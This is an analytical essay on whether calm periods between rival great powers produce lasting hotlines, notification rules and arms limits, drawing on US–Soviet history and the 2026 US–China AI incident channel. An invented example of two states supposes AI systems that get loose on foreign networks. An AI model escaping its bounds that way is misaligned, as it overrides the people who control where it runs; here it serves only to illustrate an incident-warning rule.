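# Do lulls in great-power rivalry produce lasting technical risk-reduction agreements?

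## What counts as a lull, a risk-reduction agreement and a lasting one

Hostility between rival great powers rises and falls over the decades. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962 and opened talks on limiting their missiles in November 1969, but relations worsened sharply again after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan at the end of 1979. The United States and China have had similar but shorter swings since the 1990s. In calmer periods, rivals tend to sign agreements on hotlines, rules for warships that meet at sea, caps on missiles and joint research. Some of these agreements kept working when relations next worsened, others stopped, and a few never properly started. The question is whether calm periods produce technical agreements that make accident and miscalculation less likely, and whether those agreements remain useful once the calm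 ends.

The question is especially relevant now to people who forecast AI policy. In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, planned an AI dialogue for November and extended their trade truce by two months, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they signed no formal AI agreement. The two governments had already held an official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, and the talks made no meaningful progress. That dialogue did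 not outlast the calm period that produced it. More than two years passed without another official conversation, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Singer still thinks 2026 is a much better moment than 2024. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, go further and argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Whether the precedents support that depends on which calm periods count as lulls, what counts as an agreement and how long an agreement must work to count as lasting. Settling these definitions after seeing the results makes it easy to reach a favorable answer.

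### Dating a lull without looking at its agreements

A lull is a period in which two rivals reduce hostility without ending the rivalry. Outsiders can look for four signs: leaders meet or visit each other's capitals, officials resume talks that one side had broken off, ships and aircraft have fewer dangerous encounters, and governments pause tariffs or sanctions. A period must show at least two of these signs to count as a lull, because leaders sometimes hold a summit and remain just as hostile.

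US–China relations in 2023–24 are an example of a lull. In *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook*, Gupta (2024) compared relations in December 2024 with those in spring 2023, when the two governments had practically no active channel apart from meetings of their most senior officials. By the end of 2024 they had more than 20 dialogue frameworks. Weekly round-trip passenger flights had risen from 12 to 50, compared with more than 150 before the pandemic. The two militaries were talking again, after China had cut contact in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But Gupta also records that China broke off arms-control consultations in July 2024 and fired an intercontinental missile into the South Pacific in September, while Washington kept adding restrictions on technology trade. The period still counts as a lull because hostile acts can be expected as long as the rivalry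 continues.

The list of signs of a lull deliberately excludes the signing of risk-reduction agreements. Historians often date lulls by their treaties, which is reasonable for telling the story but useless for testing whether lulls lead to treaties. Suppose there were ten lulls and four produced an agreement. Anyone who identified lulls by their agreements would find only those four and conclude that lulls always produce agreements, when the true rate is four in ten.

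Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars of development had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments kept labour unions weak, and concluded that weak unions help growth. Labour repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth rates among East Asian countries, where growth was unusually high, but only 7 per cent across a wider sample that included slow-growing countries. Geddes treats choosing the end point of a historical case by its outcome as a version of the same error. A historian who dates the end of a lull to the collapse of its main agreement would make this error, because that agreement would then last through the lull by definition.

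Event data offer a partial check on dates, though they are better for challenging a date than for setting one. Coders read news reports and score each action by one state towards another, with negative scores for conflict and positive scores for cooperation. Parus Analytics, an event-data site, plots American actions towards the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1978 using COPDAB, a collection that the political scientist Edward Azar built from the *New York Times* and regional newspapers. Riskalab's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* has monthly average scores in each direction from 1979 to 2026. A signing ceremony is itself a cooperative act and raises the score, which brings back some of the circularity. Newspapers also cover summits far better than they cover working groups.

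### Post-crisis lulls, détente and trade truces

A post-crisis lull is a period when both governments, having seen how close they came to war, behave more carefully for a while, whether or not either has adopted a policy of better relations. The months after the Cuban missile crisis are the model. This caution comes from fear, so it fades as the fear does.

Détente was a deliberate policy, which ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* defines as "a conscious effort to relax tensions". The essay attributes it to Soviet parity in nuclear weapons, the cost of the arms build-up, the American war in Vietnam, hopes of trade, and the personal conviction of Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. It accepts that a confrontation over Taiwan might lead to a similar calm between Washington and Beijing, but argues that détente does not need a crisis first. The Cuban missile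 crisis was a fresh memory in the 1970s, but it was not the main cause of the thaw. The term "détente" is best kept for the US–Soviet easing of about 1969 to 1979. Later deliberate efforts, such as the American "reset" with Russia in 2009, were narrower and much shorter.

A trade truce is an agreed pause in tariffs or export controls, usually with an end date. The parties can comply fully without addressing any military question, and because the end date is known in advance, the relationship runs from one extension to the next. Journalists often use "truce" and "detente" interchangeably. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) uses "truce" in its headline and "detente" in its summary for the same few months of US–China relations. Forecasters should keep the terms separate. Only one closed lull, that of early 2020, was mainly a trade truce, so forecasts about the present truce must either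 draw on a different kind of lull, such as that of the 1970s, or rely on a single case.

### Three classes of agreement

Governments disagree on what "risk reduction" covers. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski 2026), a compendium from the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts the proposals that states made under that heading between 2015 and 2024 into eight overlapping categories, from stockpile cuts to public education. Some states include nuclear-weapon-free zones, while others mean a small set of tools within arms control. A definition that covered all eight categories would make almost any friendly gesture between rivals a success, so it helps to split the field into three narrower classes.

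A risk-reduction measure is an agreement on communication, notification or conduct that lowers the risk of accident or miscalculation without limiting any party's capabilities. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a clear example. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy had relied on a telegraph company's messenger to send its cables. According to Lawfare, leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

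An arms limit caps or bans a weapon or an activity. SALT I is an arms limit because the two sides accepted ceilings on missile launchers in May 1972. The talks that produced it opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*.

In a joint technical programme, the rivals work together on materials, facilities or data. For example, American and Soviet engineers designed a common docking system for the Apollo–Soyuz flight, in which spacecraft from the two countries docked in orbit in 1975.

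These agreements place very different demands on a government. A hotline costs little and requires few concessions. Under a cap, each side gives up weapons that a suspicious general staff would like to have, and wants to check on the other. A joint programme needs staff, money and visas every year, so politicians can easily show displeasure by withholding them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, was due to expire in February 2026. Writing before that date, the arms-control analyst Rostker presented risk reduction as a tool for exactly the periods when treaty limits are eroding.

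Forecasters who ignore the classes of agreement will misread published odds. In mid-2026 Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, put the chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9 per cent. That forecast concerns an arms limit, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about the prospects of an incident hotline, which is much easier to agree on.

### Signed, started, still working

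Each agreement then faces three separate tests. It passes the signature test if both governments publicly committed themselves to the same undertaking in a treaty, a memorandum or a joint statement. It passes the operation test if anyone then did what the text describes, such as sending a notification, holding a meeting or exchanging data. It counts as lasting only if it also passes the downturn test, which requires that they kept doing so through the next period of sharply worse relations, such as 1979–84 between Washington and Moscow.

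In an invented case, two rival powers, Arden and Belmark, sign a memorandum during a lull, each promising to warn the other within 24 hours if one of its AI systems gets loose on foreign networks. The memorandum passes the signature test. Over the next year both governments appoint duty officers, run a test message every month and send one real warning about a runaway program, so it also passes the operation test. In the third year Arden's navy seizes a Belmark survey ship. Belmark's duty officer stops answering the monthly message, and when an Arden system does get loose the following spring, Belmark does not read the warning. Neither government has withdrawn from the memorandum and it is still legally in force, but it is dormant and has failed the downturn test. If the two governments had never appointed duty officers, it would have failed earlier, at the operation test.

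The tests form a chain, so the probability of a lasting agreement is a product:

P(lasting) = P(signed) × P(operates, given signed) × P(works through the downturn, given that it operates)

Multiplying made-up values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 gives 0.21. If a forecaster were asked how likely it is that an AI channel will work in a future crisis, but gave the chance of a signing (0.6), the estimate would be almost three times as high as it should be.

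Forecasting questions often cover only whether an agreement is reached. A question on Good Judgment Open (2025) about a US–China agreement counted any signed agreement or joint statement that both governments acknowledged. In an older pair of questions on Metaculus, forecasters gave a 26 per cent chance that Washington and Beijing would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and a 16 per cent chance that they would be party to one. Different groups of forecasters may explain part of the gap, but being party to a treaty is also a harder condition to meet than signing it. Neither question covered whether anyone would carry the treaty out.

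Some agreements do not clearly pass or fail the downturn test. A programme may finish before relations sour, as Apollo–Soyuz did, so the test never applies to it. Agreements that one side suspends during the downturn and revives afterwards are harder to classify. American and Chinese naval and air officers had held regular safety talks since 1998 when China suspended them in August 2022, and the talks were running again by April 2024. The talks survived the downturn, which most agreements do not, but they were missing during the months when they would have been most useful. It is fairest to mark such agreements as interrupted and give any count twice, once with them among the lasting agreements and once without.

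### The closed lulls

By these signs there are ten closed lulls, six between Washington and Moscow and four between Washington and Beijing.

| Lull | What opened it | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1959 to May 1960 | Nikita Khrushchev tours the United States, September 1959 | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane; the Paris summit collapses |
| US–Soviet, 1963–64 | Both sides step back after Cuba | Khrushchev falls, October 1964; the Vietnam War grows |
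| US–Soviet, 1969–79 | Missile talks open, November 1969 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan, December 1979 |
| US–Soviet, 1985–91 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power; Geneva summit, November 1985 | The Soviet Union dissolves, December 1991 |
| US–Russian, 1992–2002, with a break over Kosovo in 1999 | Regular summits with Boris Yeltsin | Washington leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, June 2002; quarrel over Iraq follows |
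| US–Russian, 2009–11 | The "reset" | Disputes over Libya and missile defence |
| US–China, 1997–98 | Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton exchange state visits | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 |
| US–China, 2013–15 | Xi Jinping and Barack Obama meet at Sunnylands, June 2013 | Confrontation in the South China Sea |
| US–China, early 2020 | "Phase One" trade deal, January | Recriminations over Covid-19, from March |
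| US–China, November 2023 to end of 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California | Donald Trump returns to office; tariff war in 2025 |

Several of these dates are open to challenge. The thaw of 1959–60 is barely visible in COPDAB, where American actions towards the Soviet Union are negative throughout 1948–62, though steadier in the late 1950s than before. The end of the 1963–64 lull is less clear than it appears in the table, because relations in the same series stay roughly neutral from 1962 to 1970. Arguably, the calm after the Cuban missile crisis continued into détente.

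Détente has the opposite problem, because the event data would shorten it at both ends. Parus Analytics reads the same COPDAB series as showing US–Soviet interaction turning positive only in 1971, peaking around Nixon's resignation in 1974, and returning to its post-Cuba level by 1976. On that reading, détente lasted about five years. But the post-Cuba level was neutral, so goodwill had faded by 1976, though a downturn had not yet begun. The invasion of Afghanistan therefore remains the better closing date.

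The 1990s are hard to classify because a lull presupposes a rivalry, and it is arguable whether Russia and the United States had one in 1992. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in spring 1999, Russia broke off most of its contacts with the alliance. The classification also depends on whether that episode counts as a brief interruption or as a real downturn that tested every agreement signed since 1985.

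Among the lulls with China, 2013–15 is the weakest case. It qualifies only on summits and official talks, because Chinese and American forces had dangerous encounters at sea and in the air in the same years. The latest lull that has ended could be dated earlier, from June 2023, because Gupta dates the improvement from Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that month. Dating the early 2020 lull by a trade deal avoids the circularity ruled out above, because a tariff deal falls in none of the three classes of agreement.

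Dropping 1959–60, folding 1963–64 into détente and treating 1985–2002 as a single lull would reduce the count from ten lulls to seven. Splitting the 1990s at Kosovo would instead raise it from ten to eleven. With so few cases, reclassifying one can shift a base rate by ten percentage points or more.

The list excludes the present truce because it has not ended. The truce dates from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, which followed a spring of escalating tariffs and left what Liang (2025), in *Pacific Dialogue*, called a "fragile, phased balance". It was due to lapse on 10 November 2026, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September that it would run to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). Beijing extended its own suspension of trade measures on 9 November (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce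 by 2 months*, 2026). The truce's final length is therefore unknown, and treating its length so far as final would bias the average, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. An AI incident channel set up under this truce can already pass or fail the signature and operation tests, but it can't be graded on the downturn test until a downturn occurs.

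## Why rivals sign in calm periods and why some agreements outlive them

With only ten closed lulls to examine, it is easy to fit almost any explanation to them afterwards. But political scientists have offered several explanations for why rivals sign when they do, and these lead to different expectations about the next downturn, so the cases can count against some of them. Most of the writing concerns arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. That definition covers hotlines as well as missile caps, and some of the disagreement comes from writers applying arguments about caps to everything else.

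### Gray's paradox

The most pessimistic explanation comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards* (1992), a history of twentieth-century attempts to limit arms. Under what Gray called the arms control paradox, the more two states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in arms control, while friendly states can agree easily but gain little by it. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) gives the example of Britain and France, with either of which the United States could presumably sign an arms treaty but has no use for one.

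Gray believed that politics drives weapons programmes. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he complained that American officials treated the arms race as a system they could adjust without addressing the political quarrel. Soviet military programmes followed five-year economic plans and responded much more to the overall size of the American defence effort than to any one American weapon, so a cap on a single weapon left the main causes of the build-up in place. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that the negotiating process could never improve US–Soviet relations by itself. On this account, a lull produces agreements much as it produces summits and cultural exchanges, and the agreements should end when the lull does.

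The best answer to Gray's *House of Cards* is Robert Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, published a year earlier. Jervis argued that hostile states almost always share some important military interests, because a war can leave both of them worse off. If each side's missiles are vulnerable and each suspects that the other may strike first, either might attack only because it expects an attack, although both would have preferred peace. An agreement that calms this fear is valuable only between enemies, because friends have no such fear. But Jervis also conceded that the arms control successes of the late 1980s came while the Soviet system was liberalising, and that obstacles that had been enormous under Brezhnev disappeared under Gorbachev.

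Gray's own evidence includes a treaty signed by a hostile state. He thought the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, suited Moscow because it closed off a contest in advanced technology. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues more generally that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and competitive advantage at once, with the ABM Treaty as the example. If so, a government may sign even without a lull because it hopes to gain on its rival. Gray's followers have a case that such treaties are bad for the United States, but that does not show that hostile states cannot reach them.

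Calm does not make agreements unnecessary, contrary to the other half of the paradox, because weapons can outlast the calm. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, an essay from the end of the Cold War, pointed out that the strategic arms reduction treaty then under negotiation would leave each side with an arsenal about as large as when the talks began in 1982. Those arsenals would still be there if relations soured again.

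Gray's paradox applies least to risk-reduction measures. Trachtenberg does not object to regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, and suggests reviving existing military channels, though with low expectations. Sibylle Bauer notes that arms control now includes confidence-building measures and information exchanges, which do not limit forces. An essay in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the US–Russian record found that arms control is possible in both tense and calm periods.

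### Learning from a near-disaster

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, gave a more hopeful account. A regime here is a set of rules and expectations that governments follow on one subject even if they agree on little else. Nye looked at how much the two superpowers had learned in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. Nye argued that this learning shaped the rules, which in turn influenced what the superpowers learned next.

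A near-disaster should bring rivals to agreement sooner. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso 2021) argues that nuclear crises have sobered everyone involved, and Nye (2012) recalled in a newspaper column that Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared losing control of events over Cuba. That fear is about accidents more than arsenals. *Of Hawks, Doves* (Allison, Carnesale and Nye 1985) calls people who worry most about losing control "owls", and its remedies include firmer civilian control of nuclear weapons and better preparation of leaders for crises. A crisis should therefore lead to hotlines and notification rules sooner than to caps on weapons. Some of these agreements should also survive a downturn in relations, since the officials who run them can pass on the lesson after the frightened leaders have left office.

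However, people can draw other lessons from a crisis. Washington had a 17-to-1 advantage in nuclear weapons in 1962, according to Nye, and a Soviet general could reasonably conclude that the remedy was more missiles. A comparison in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) is also awkward for the learning view. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, with Cuba still a fresh memory. The similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, when the fear was almost a decade old, because satellites had by then made it much easier for each side to check on the other. Fear was not enough to produce a cap on weapons, though it may have been enough for the 1963 hotline.

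### Unsettled politics at home

In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman looks for the cause inside each state. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or a wave of protest makes outsiders less sure how a government will behave. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty can make agreements possible, though political scientists usually treat it as an obstacle to cooperation.

If American officials are 90 per cent sure that Moscow would cheat on any deal, they have no reason to sign one. If a new Soviet leader takes over and their estimate falls to 60 per cent, they still expect cheating, but a deal with intrusive inspections is now worth the risk. Vaynman calls this "risking". Doubt can also grow between governments that used to trust each other. If the estimated chance of cheating rises from 10 to 40 per cent, an informal understanding no longer feels safe, so they write it down and agree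 to exchange some data. Vaynman calls this "hedging".

Vaynman's main example of risking is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). Three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The treaty alone does not favor Vaynman's explanation over Gray's, because Gray could also explain it by crediting Gorbachev. The inspections are better evidence for Vaynman's explanation. American officials would hardly have insisted on such intrusive inspections if they had concluded that the Soviet Union was no longer hostile.

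But political change can also prevent or end agreements. In the game-theory model of *Re-election and Renegotiation*, the threat of losing an election helps negotiations succeed in some conditions and makes them fail in others. Germany and Japan abandoned interwar naval limits after political changes at home. Vaynman (2014), in the dissertation behind the book, found that leadership changes and unrest both made agreements more likely in data from 1816 to 2007, but this does not imply that those agreements lasted longer.

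It is also hard to separate the effects of new leaders from those of lulls. At least four of the ten closed lulls began within a year of a new leader taking office in one of the rival countries: Nixon in 1969, Gorbachev in 1985, Obama in 2009 and Xi in 2013. An agreement from those years could have resulted from the calm, from the new leader, or from a calm that the new leader brought about. The most useful cases for telling these effects apart are new leaders who arrived without a lull and lulls that began under established leaders.

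### Seeing enough without showing too much

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. This is odd, because two rivals that agreed to build fewer weapons could keep the same balance of power and save money. Fear that the other side will cheat is the usual explanation, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete because inspectors could catch the cheating.

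One explanation for why rivals fail to agree on arms limits is that inspections can reveal too much. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating would probably be caught (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). In a hypothetical case, a treaty might need inspections with a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, while any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance would also show the inspectors how to destroy the base. No level of inspection would then work, and the two sides would go on arming.

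Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in interwar diplomacy. The naval powers limited large warships because a battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, where spies and journalists could watch. They never limited armies or air forces, because civilian factories and conscripts could switch to military use quickly and only inspectors could have tracked the change. Britain refused inspectors partly to hide its depleted war stocks, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

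Technology or clever procedure can ease the problem, as satellites did for SALT I. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections at any time and place, which their own side could not have accepted. They proposed monitoring one production site with a sensor that recognised banned missiles without revealing the details of others. A neutral inspectorate could also help if both sides trusted it. Iraq had reason to distrust the inspectors in the 1990s, when the CIA reportedly penetrated the international inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

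The strongest objection is that governments may refuse a deal they could verify. An article on Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a bargain, and either may hold out for better terms. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it, so long haggling cannot prevent an agreement. They argue that only the existence of a shared gain matters, not how the two sides divide it. This is true inside the model, but relying on it makes their conclusion that a deal will always follow when the trade-off disappears look too strong. They also argue that hawks can block treaties because the monitoring is inadequate, but hawks who want superiority may still oppose a treaty with adequate monitoring.

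The trade-off barely applies to a hotline or a rule about how ships behave when they meet, because each side can see whether the other has answered or turned away. Incident notification is harder to monitor, because a government can check that a warning arrived but cannot easily know about incidents its rival kept quiet. Monitoring is also harder where military and civilian activity look alike. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on cyber weapons to be harder to monitor than limits on warships for this reason, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses to some degree.

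### Why some agreements survive the downturn

The standard model of what happens after signing is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. If they expect to meet again, the prospect of losing future cooperation can keep them complying.

Let T be what a government gets in a round when it cheats and the other complies, C what it gets when both comply, and P what it gets after the agreement has broken down. Let δ be the weight on the future, a number between 0 and 1, so that a payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff now. Suppose that each government complies until it sees the other cheat, and then stops for good. Complying in every round is worth

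C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

Cheating brings T once and P in every later round:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is the extra gain from cheating once, and the bottom is that gain plus C − P, the loss in each later round. A government therefore doesn't need to care as much about the future to keep the agreement when cheating offers little or a breakdown would hurt a lot.

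The table uses invented payoffs for two agreements, both with C = 4 and P = 0. An arms limit has T = 10 because secretly building the banned weapon could bring a large advantage. A notification rule has T = 5 because a government gains little by staying silent. The weight on the future is 0.7 in the lull and 0.4 in the downturn.

| | Arms limit | Notification rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which both comply | (10 − 4) / (10 − 0) = 0.6 | (5 − 4) / (5 − 0) = 0.2 |
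| Lull, δ = 0.7: value of complying | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Lull: value of cheating | 10 | 5 |
| Downturn, δ = 0.4: value of complying | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Downturn: value of cheating | 10 | 5 |
| Outcome | Signed in the lull, fails in the downturn | Signed in the lull, survives the downturn |

δ depends on leaders' patience and on the chance that there will be another round. If leaders value next year at 95 per cent of this year, a 74 per cent chance that the agreement continues gives a δ of about 0.7, and a 42 per cent chance gives about 0.4. A downturn can thus destroy an agreement without making anyone less patient, because both governments come to expect that it will end. A fixed end date is worse still, because if both sides know which round is last, they have no reason to comply in it, and so no reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the start. Agreements with an expiry date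 therefore depend on both sides expecting an extension.

A joint technical programme may instead fail because stopping it loses little, even though the temptation to cheat is also small. With T = 2, C = 1 and P = 0, it needs a δ of 0.5, so it also starts in the lull and stops in the downturn.

Payoffs also change in a downturn. A secret advantage in weapons is worth more when war seems closer. If T for the arms limit rises from 10 to 14, the threshold rises to 0.71 and the limit would fail even at the lull's δ. Accidents become more dangerous too. If P for the notification rule falls from 0 to −5, its threshold drops to 0.1. Hostility then makes the rule both more useful and easier to sustain, the opposite of what Gray expects.

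This argument depends on both governments wanting fewer accidents, and they may not. Jervis points out that the chance of events getting out of control is a main source of caution in a crisis and a main way to put pressure on an opponent. A government that thinks its rival is more afraid of accidents may prefer to leave the hotline unanswered. If silence is worth 8 instead of 5, the notification rule needs a δ of 0.5 and fails in the downturn along with the cap. The survival of a hotline with China depends more on whether China sees it mainly as protection or as something to withhold from a worried opponent than on how technical the text is.

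### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides detect cheating at once. Coe and Vaynman's model also includes a weight on the future and a return to hostility after detected cheating, but it allows for undetected cheating. If a cheat can collect T for two rounds before the other side finds out, the arms limit needs a δ of about 0.77 and the notification rule about 0.45. Governments would then refuse the arms limit even in the lull, and the notification rule would fail in the downturn. Even a modest rule therefore needs a way for each side to detect violations quickly.

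False alarms do similar damage. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of them doesn't change their results much, but that higher rates make a deal harder to sustain because a government that complied may still be punished. In the simple game, if there is a 20 per cent chance in each round that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the thresholds rise from 0.6 to 0.75 and from 0.2 to 0.25. Real governments can ask for an explanation before they retaliate, which is one reason to attach regular meetings to an agreement.

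Governments also sometimes resume cooperation after stopping, as China did when it returned to the naval safety talks. A government that expects forgiveness has less to lose by cheating, but forgiveness also lets an agreement recover from a mistake or an unrelated quarrel. The version of the game in which stopping is permanent leaves out the interrupted agreements in the record.

The game also leaves out the officials who carry out an agreement. An office that sends a monthly message may keep sending it until a minister orders it to stop, and ministers have more urgent business when relations worsen. Bureaucrats can also undermine an agreement that leaders still support, by refusing visas or sending junior officials who cannot make decisions. Legal form can make an agreement more or less likely to last. A treaty with a notice period gives the other side time to respond to a withdrawal, which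 reduces the gain from leaving suddenly, while a memorandum can go dormant without an announcement. But renouncing a treaty is also more conspicuous, and a politician who wants to show anger may not bother to renounce an obscure memorandum.

### What the cases should show

| Explanation | When rivals should sign | What should happen in a downturn | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray's paradox | After relations have already improved | Agreements lapse or go dormant | Agreements that rivals sign and keep while relations are hostile |
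| Crisis learning | Soon after a near-disaster, with accident measures before caps | Accident measures survive while officials remember the crisis | Near-disasters that lead to no agreement, or caps that come first |
| Domestic change | Soon after a change of leader or unrest, whether or not there is a lull | No clear expectation; the next change may end the agreement | Agreements that cluster under settled leaders |
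| Monitoring trade-off | When each side can check compliance alone, or inspections reveal little else | Agreements that rely on satellites or direct observation outlast those that need visitors | Hostile states that open sensitive sites to each other |
| Repeated game | When both expect the relationship to continue | Rules with little to gain from cheating outlast caps | Caps that outlast notification rules from the same lull |

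Several explanations can be right at once, and in most lulls they predict the same outcome. The best way to separate them is to compare two agreements between the same governments in the same lull. Washington and Moscow signed SALT I and an agreement on incidents at sea within days of each other in May 1972. The leaders, the recent crises and the state of relations were the same for both, so none of these can explain a difference in how they fared after 1979. If the naval agreement lasted and the SALT I cap did not, the likely reasons are the payoffs from cheating and how easily it could be detected. If both failed, the comparison favors Gray's argument. If both survived, either the δ of 0.4 in the worked example was too low for that downturn, or cheating on the cap offered less gain than its critics supposed.

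## US–Soviet agreements from the Cuban crisis to the end of détente

Both of the May 1972 agreements kept working after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. American and Soviet naval officers met every year from 1980 to 1984 to discuss incidents at sea. Both governments stayed roughly within the SALT ceilings, although SALT I had expired in 1977 and the Senate never voted on SALT II. This fits poorly with Gray's expectation that agreements fade with the goodwill behind them, and with the simple repeated game, in which the cap should have failed. Other agreements did worse. Washington let much of its scientific cooperation with Moscow lapse, and the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war seems to have changed nobody's behaviour.

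### The thaw of 1959–60

The first lull produced one agreement, the Antarctic Treaty, but the thaw had little to do with it. In May 1958, sixteen months before Khrushchev toured the United States, Eisenhower invited eleven other governments to negotiate over Antarctica. Their scientists had worked there together during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort. The twelve governments signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions from the continent, set territorial claims aside, and gave each country's observers the right to enter any station at any time. The Soviet Union would not accept such inspections at home, but it had nothing to hide in Antarctica. American observers were still inspecting foreign stations in the early 1980s.

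Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* groups the Antarctic Treaty with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the 1971 ban on placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. All three count as arms limits, but they kept nuclear weapons out of places that had none, so neither the US nor the Soviet military had to give anything up.

The thaw achieved nothing on accidents. Western governments had already persuaded Moscow to send experts to a 1958 Geneva conference on preventing surprise attack, but it ended without a result, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The same year, Schelling and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested a direct link between the two leaders. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that Gorkin put the idea to Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960 and that both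 liked it. By then the Paris summit had collapsed. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart thinks Khrushchev would have pursued détente even after the U-2 affair if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American spying, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. Whether or not that is right, the lull lasted eight months, which left little time to negotiate anything new.

### The 1963 hotline and test ban

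Washington formally proposed a link between heads of government in April 1962, and Moscow added one to its disarmament plan that July. But the Soviet delegates would not agree to the link separately from the rest of the plan, which called for general and complete disarmament. On 12 December 1962, six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans suggested in Geneva that the two sides could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time. The two governments signed a memorandum on the hotline in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The idea was five years old by then, but the crisis made both governments willing to accept it on its own.

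The hotline connected the capitals by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Each government ran the equipment on its own soil. The Pentagon's machines printed Russian and the Kremlin's printed English, so each leader could write in his own language. The designers rejected a telephone because a hasty phrase or an interpreter's mistake could make a crisis worse. Operators have tested the line daily since August 1963.

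The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August. Talks on ending nuclear tests had begun in 1958 but stalled over inspections. Washington wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered two or three. In July 1963 Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. The Cuban crisis probably helped too, as did public alarm about radioactive fallout. Neither superpower tested in those places again. American officials complained in the 1980s that debris from Soviet underground tests had drifted abroad, which the treaty also forbids, but the treaty is still in force.

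### What leaders used the hotline for

Neither government has published an official list of hotline messages. Simon and Simon know of 11 episodes of hotline use during the Cold War and date the first to June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Arms Control Association dates the first use to November 1963, after Kennedy's assassination. Scholars can easily read only the 1967 correspondence, so most judgements about how well the line worked depend on that week's messages.

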